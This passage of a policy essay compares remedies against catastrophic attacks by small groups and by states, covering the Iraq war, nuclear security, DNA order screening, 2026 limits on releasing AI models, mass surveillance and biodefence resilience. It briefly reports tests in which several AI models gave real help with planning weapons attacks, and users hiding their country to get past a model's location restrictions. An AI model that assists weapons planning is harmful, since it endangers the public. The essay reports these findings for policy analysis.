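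Governments may have more to control in biology, because a person with a dangerous model still has to buy DNA and equipment. They could therefore still block those purchases after failing to restrict access to the model.

Rival powers also have a common interest in keeping catastrophic weapons from terrorists. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of a long-running unofficial dialogue consider whether their countries could work together against misuse of AI by such groups. Cooperation is difficult because a government that tells its rival how terrorists might use a model to break into a power grid also tells the rival how to do it.

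## What have governments done in the belief that small groups are the greater threat?

The Bush administration used its claim about the "embittered few" to argue that the United States should sometimes attack first. In *The National Security Strategy of the United States of America*, it acknowledged that lawyers usually accept a first strike only when an attack is imminent, and that they look for signs such as armies and fleets preparing for battle. Terrorists give no such warning, so the administration wanted a looser idea of imminence. It was prepared to act even if it did not know when or where the enemy would attack.

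This blurred the difference between pre-emptive and preventive war. A pre-emptive attack forestalls one that the enemy is about to launch, while a preventive attack removes a danger that might appear years later. The administration spoke of pre-emption, but its reasoning covered both. "The greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction," it wrote. A small chance of an enormous disaster can justify drastic action on the basis of expected harm, but that calculation also requires estimates of how far a war would reduce the chance and how many people the war would kill.

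The administration warned other countries not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression. It promised that its own attacks would always aim to eliminate a specific threat, but any government that starts a war can make the same claim.

### From al-Qaeda to Iraq

The administration wrote that deterrence "will not work" against terrorists but was only "less likely to work" against the leaders of what it called rogue states. It connected the two threats by pointing out that some governments that sponsored terrorism also sought weapons of mass destruction. If terrorists could not be deterred and could get the worst weapons only from a state, disarming the state seemed the safest course.

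Attacking a state can be a sensible response to a group that depends on it. In 2001 the Taliban government was sheltering al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, and the American invasion destroyed al-Qaeda's bases there. The case for attacking Iraq was much harder to make, because it held only if Saddam Hussein had the weapons, was willing to give them to al-Qaeda, and could not be deterred from doing so. Suicidal hijackers are hard to deter, but that was not evidence that Saddam would be, because he had a country to lose. Lieber and Press later showed how hard it would be for any government to hide such a transfer.

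The evidence about the weapons was also poor. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported in January 2003, two months before the invasion, that its inspectors had found no evidence of prohibited nuclear activity. According to *At the Crossroads* (2004), a report from the Center for Counterproliferation Research at the Pentagon's National Defense University, investigators found after the invasion that Iraq had taken no major steps to restart its nuclear programme since inspectors left in 1998. Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons, though, and the former head of his uranium enrichment programme had hidden documents and equipment at home. Looters ransacked Iraqi nuclear sites after the invasion, although inspectors eventually accounted for all the uranium.

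According to Peter Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The war also led former officials of Saddam's government to join forces with al-Qaeda members, an alliance it was supposed to prevent. The resulting organisation, al-Qaeda in Iraq, carried out the chlorine bombings.

If a terrorist nuclear bomb would kill 500,000 people, the invasion would have had to reduce the chance of such an attack by about 41 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as the 204,418 the war caused. In Bunn's model, stopping every deliberate transfer by every government reduces the risk by only about one percentage point per decade. At that rate, the bomb would have had to kill about 20 million people for the war to prevent as many deaths within ten years as it caused. This rough calculation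 leaves out Iraqi soldiers and anyone Saddam would have killed had he stayed in power, but neither omission is likely to close so large a gap.

Bergen adds that before September 2001 senior officials were preoccupied with hostile states and discounted al-Qaeda despite repeated CIA warnings. Immediately after the attacks, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and others pressed for strikes on countries such as Iraq. The officials who declared small groups the greater threat therefore still thought largely in terms of states, and they had an army to respond with.

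### How officials have ranked the threats since

American officials began to rank states above terrorists again during Barack Obama's presidency. According to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Obama's Pentagon eventually ranked Russia first and terrorism last, after Russia seized Crimea. Donald Trump's first administration made the change explicit in the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy*, which named rivalry between states, rather than terrorism, as the country's main security concern.

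The department still considered small groups dangerous. It warned that advances in bioengineering were making biological weapons easier to obtain, and that non-state actors could buy much of the new technology commercially. It now ranked states first because it judged the dangers from China and Russia to be larger and growing.

| Year | Document | Main concern | Place of terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
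| 2002 | National Security Strategy | Terrorists and hostile governments with WMD | At the top |
| 2018 | National Defense Strategy | China and Russia | A "persistent condition" |
| 2022 | National Defense Strategy | China, then Russia | A secondary threat |
| 2025 | National Security Strategy | Borders and migration | One of several cross-border threats |
| 2026 | National Defense Strategy | The American homeland, then China | Groups able and willing to strike the United States |
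| 2026 | Annual Threat Assessment | Organised crime, drugs and migration | Listed just before competition between major powers |

Trump's second administration has changed the order of threats again. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) calls the nation-state the world's "fundamental political unit" and border security the "primary element of national security". It also judges that the country's borders are at no risk of military invasion, which was also part of the case for the 2002 comparison. The defence strategy of January 2026, as quoted in Defense.info's *Restoring Strategic Coherence*, promises a "resource-sustainable approach" to Islamist terrorists. CSIS describes that strategy's concern about international terrorism as limited, and explains that such concern has faded as the attacks of 2001 recede and no major attack has followed.

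The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (March 2026) lists transnational crime, drug trafficking and migration first among its top concerns for the homeland, followed by Islamist terrorism, major-power competition and WMD. Non-state actors are therefore prominent again, but most are smugglers and drug traffickers. Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 Americans in the year to September 2025, while terrorists killed 28 people in the United States that year. Drug cartels can do enormous harm without catastrophic weapons, though they do it by selling drugs to willing buyers over many years.

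The agencies judge that al-Qaeda and Islamic State are much weaker than at their peaks, though together they still have 27,000 to 46,000 members. They think a terrorist attack would most likely come from a lone attacker already living in the United States. They expect the danger from states to grow, and project that the number of missiles able to reach the country will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

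The discussion of WMD is almost entirely about governments. The agencies believe that China, North Korea and Russia probably retain the ability to make and use biological weapons. They also report that Russia has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022, many times the number of known chemical attacks by small groups.

The agencies treat AI mainly as a contest between countries. China wants to overtake the United States by 2030, and AI already helps armed forces choose targets and may help them design weapons. The agencies also warn that people must keep control of the machines. The section on AI does not discuss whether chatbots could help terrorists make a weapon. The section on cyberattacks describes criminals and activists as increasingly aggressive.

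This emphasis makes sense in a report that looks mainly at the next twelve months. An attack with a 0.1% chance this year would hardly belong in it, even if the attack could kill millions. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what the agencies expect to deal with soon than of which threats have the greatest expected harm.

### Guarding uranium and changing the law

Governments have also tried to keep catastrophic weapons from small groups without going to war. The most direct way is to guard or destroy nuclear material so that it can't be stolen. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and American power stations bought it as fuel. The number of countries with weapons-usable nuclear material fell from 52 in 1992 to 22 today.

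In 2002 the Group of Eight, which then included Russia, agreed to spend up to $20 billion on a global partnership against proliferation. In Bunn's model, better security reduces the risk of a nuclear terrorist attack from 29% to 14% per decade. With damage of $4 trillion per attack, that reduction would be worth about $600 billion per decade, so the partnership would pay for itself even if Bunn had overestimated the benefit thirtyfold. This comparison favours the partnership in one respect, because some of its money had to pay for other work, such as destroying chemical weapons and dismantling old submarines.

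Locks and guards are little use if selling weapon components is legal. In April 2004, soon after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all UN members to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments must also refuse to help such attempts, protect dangerous materials and control exports. Earlier treaties bound only the states that joined them and mostly covered states' own weapons.

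More than 180 governments have reported to the committee that oversees the resolution. The reports show that many have passed laws, but not whether their customs officers can recognise a centrifuge part. The resolution sets no penalties, and poorer governments may lack the money and staff to enforce it. Some countries also objected that fifteen Council members were legislating for the whole world. Still, the resolution costs little, and a prosecutor can now act against a middleman before anyone has built a weapon.

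### Checking who buys DNA

Biology has no equivalent of enriched uranium, but anyone building a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening gives governments a way to stop an attacker after AI has supplied a plan and before laboratory work begins.

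Screening works only if nearly every company does it properly. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. AI can also redesign a toxin so that it no longer resembles the version on the list. Microsoft scientists and their colleagues reported in 2025 that some screening software missed many such designs. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made the toxins, so it is unclear how many would have been dangerous.

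*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that the United States make screening of DNA orders compulsory. Screening would cover both the customer and what the ordered sequence would do. Similar rules would apply to buyers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, and the machines themselves would have to block dangerous sequences.

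Screening delays honest scientists, creates extra work for companies, and may drive customers to foreign suppliers that ask fewer questions. If 95% of the market screens, an attacker who knows this will try the other 5%. Screening also does little to stop a government, which can build its own synthesisers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) likewise says that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a state programme mostly has to be deterred.

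### Who may use the strongest AI models?

The American government began to intervene in the release of AI models in 2026. A presidential order in June set out a voluntary arrangement for companies to let officials examine their strongest models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare describes the result as licensing in all but name.

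Such controls can give software companies time to repair flaws and officials time to test for dangerous abilities. Thirty days is short compared with the three to seven months before open-weight models catch up, and very short compared with the time needed to prepare for an epidemic. Withdrawing a model also takes it away from people who use it for defence.

Restricting the best models helps less if weaker ones are dangerous enough, because a group needs only one model that will help. Bergen cites tests in which the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 models about weapons of mass destruction. Fifteen provided information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave what the testers considered real assistance with making a weapon or planning an attack. Rules about location are also easy to evade. Kaelber notes that the users in Anthropic's five biological cases had hidden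 which countries they were in.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose replacing voluntary arrangements with laws that require developers of advanced models to test them for biological dangers before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. Companies that did this well could receive tax credits and some protection from lawsuits. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues accept that regulation carries compliance costs, and worry that rules which slow American research too much would also slow the development of vaccines and other defences.

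These rules also affect relations between states. A government that examines a powerful hacking model before anyone else can use the time to protect its own networks, but its spies could use the model to attack other countries' networks. Rival governments may therefore see a safety measure against terrorists as preparation for attacks on their own networks.

### Watching everyone

If defenders cannot keep people from getting dangerous knowledge or materials, they could monitor people instead. Bostrom imagined an extreme version he called the high-tech panopticon. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would intervene if someone seemed to be preparing a catastrophic attack. He calculated that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world economic output.

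The earlier example with invented numbers shows why surveillance is attractive. In that example, eighty people who were willing and able to cause a catastrophe created a 55% risk of one each year. If surveillance stopped 99% of them, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.8%. Few other measures could reduce the risk so much when the attackers' choice of weapon is unknown.

Screening for such people would produce many false alarms. In the same example, there are 8,000 willing people among the world's 8 billion. A system that recognises 99% of them and wrongly accuses one innocent person in a thousand will flag 7,920 dangerous people and about 8 million harmless ones. The police would have to investigate roughly a thousand innocent people for every dangerous one.

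Real surveillance has been far less ambitious, and some of it has achieved little. After September 2001 the US National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' telephone calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the country in which these records changed the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. Targeted surveillance of known suspects has a much better record, but it misses the unsuspected person Bostrom had in mind.

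Bostrom did not recommend building the panopticon now, and he recognised that a tyrant could use it. It was meant to address the threat from individuals, and it would not stop the governments that ran it from fighting wars or entering arms races. He proposed stronger global governance for those dangers.

### Making an attack do less harm

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that threatening retaliation and restricting access to the necessary tools are not enough to prevent biological attacks. Investigators may be unable to tell who released a germ, or even whether anyone did, and the tools are spreading too widely to control. They propose "deterrence by resilience", which means limiting the damage and recovering so quickly that an attack no longer seems worthwhile.

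The proposals start with noticing outbreaks early, through permanent monitoring of wastewater with genetic sequencing that can detect germs nobody was looking for. A reserve of private laboratories and factories would stand ready to design and make tests, drugs and vaccines, much as US airlines promise aircraft to the armed forces in an emergency. Hospitals would sign contracts for clinical trials before a crisis. Better forensic methods would help investigators tell whether an outbreak was natural, an accident or an attack, and trace its source.

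Resilience is close to what Snyder called deterrence by denial. The Bush administration made the same argument in 2002, when it wrote that limiting the effects of WMD would help to discourage enemies from seeking them. Resilience probably would discourage a government that hoped to win a war with a biological weapon, but it is less likely to discourage the apocalyptic residual or a group that mainly wants to spread fear. Early detection and good masks save lives even if they don't deter anyone.

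Resilience measures also save lives when there is no attacker. Covid-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths, and the International Monetary Fund estimated that it would cost about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. If better preparation reduced the harm from another pandemic of that size by only 5%, it would save 350,000 lives and $690 billion. This makes resilience easier to justify than measures that depend on a guess about terrorists, and it partly answers Arnold and Mauroni's complaint that nightmare scenarios drive policy on unconventional weapons.

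Other American specialists have reached similar conclusions. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to its list of technology priorities and called for investment in disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and the tracing of attacks. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, urges governments to build several layers of defence before someone proves that an AI-enabled biological weapon works. Politicians may find these defences hard to fund, because if no attack came, it would be unclear whether the defences had worked or had never been needed.

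### Safety from one enemy at the price of another

Most of these remedies work much better against small groups than against states.

| Remedy | Against small groups | Against states | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war | Only if the state really supports the group | Can remove a weak government | Mass casualties and new armed groups |
| Guarding nuclear material | Strong | Little effect on states that make their own | Money, and cooperation between rivals |
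| Resolution 1540 | Useful if governments enforce it | Restrains transfers, but not their own arsenals | Administrative work |
| DNA screening | Useful if nearly all suppliers take part | Weak | Delays and compliance costs |
| Limits on AI models | Buy some time | Buy some time | Lost uses, including defence |
| Mass surveillance | Potentially strong | None | Oppression and false alarms |
| Resilience | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | Continuous spending |

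Resilience is the only one of these measures that clearly helps against both small groups and states, but only against the kinds of attack it prepares for, so wastewater monitoring, for example, does not protect against missiles.

Some measures reduce one danger but increase the other. The Bush administration wanted missile defences against small hostile states, and in 2002 it withdrew the United States from the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Trump now plans a larger system, the Golden Dome. Missile defences would not stop a terrorist who hid a bomb in a shipping container. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that Russia sees them as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, and that Chinese officials probably fear the Golden Dome will make the United States more willing to attack China in a crisis. Both countries are developing weapons to get past such defences.

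Biological defence can cause similar suspicion. The same agencies think that rival governments keep offensive chemical and biological programmes partly because those governments believe the United States and its allies have them. A new laboratory that studies dangerous germs to make vaccines may look like a weapons laboratory to other governments. It also trains more people to handle such germs and creates another place where an accident could happen. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, the deadliest biological attack in recent American history came from inside the country's defence programme. Monitoring, masks and vaccine factories carry much less of these risks than research on the germs.

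Rivalry between states can also undo protection against small groups. American experts spent two decades helping Russia guard its nuclear material. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and the United States imposed sanctions, Russia ended most of that work, although it still had uranium and plutonium to guard.
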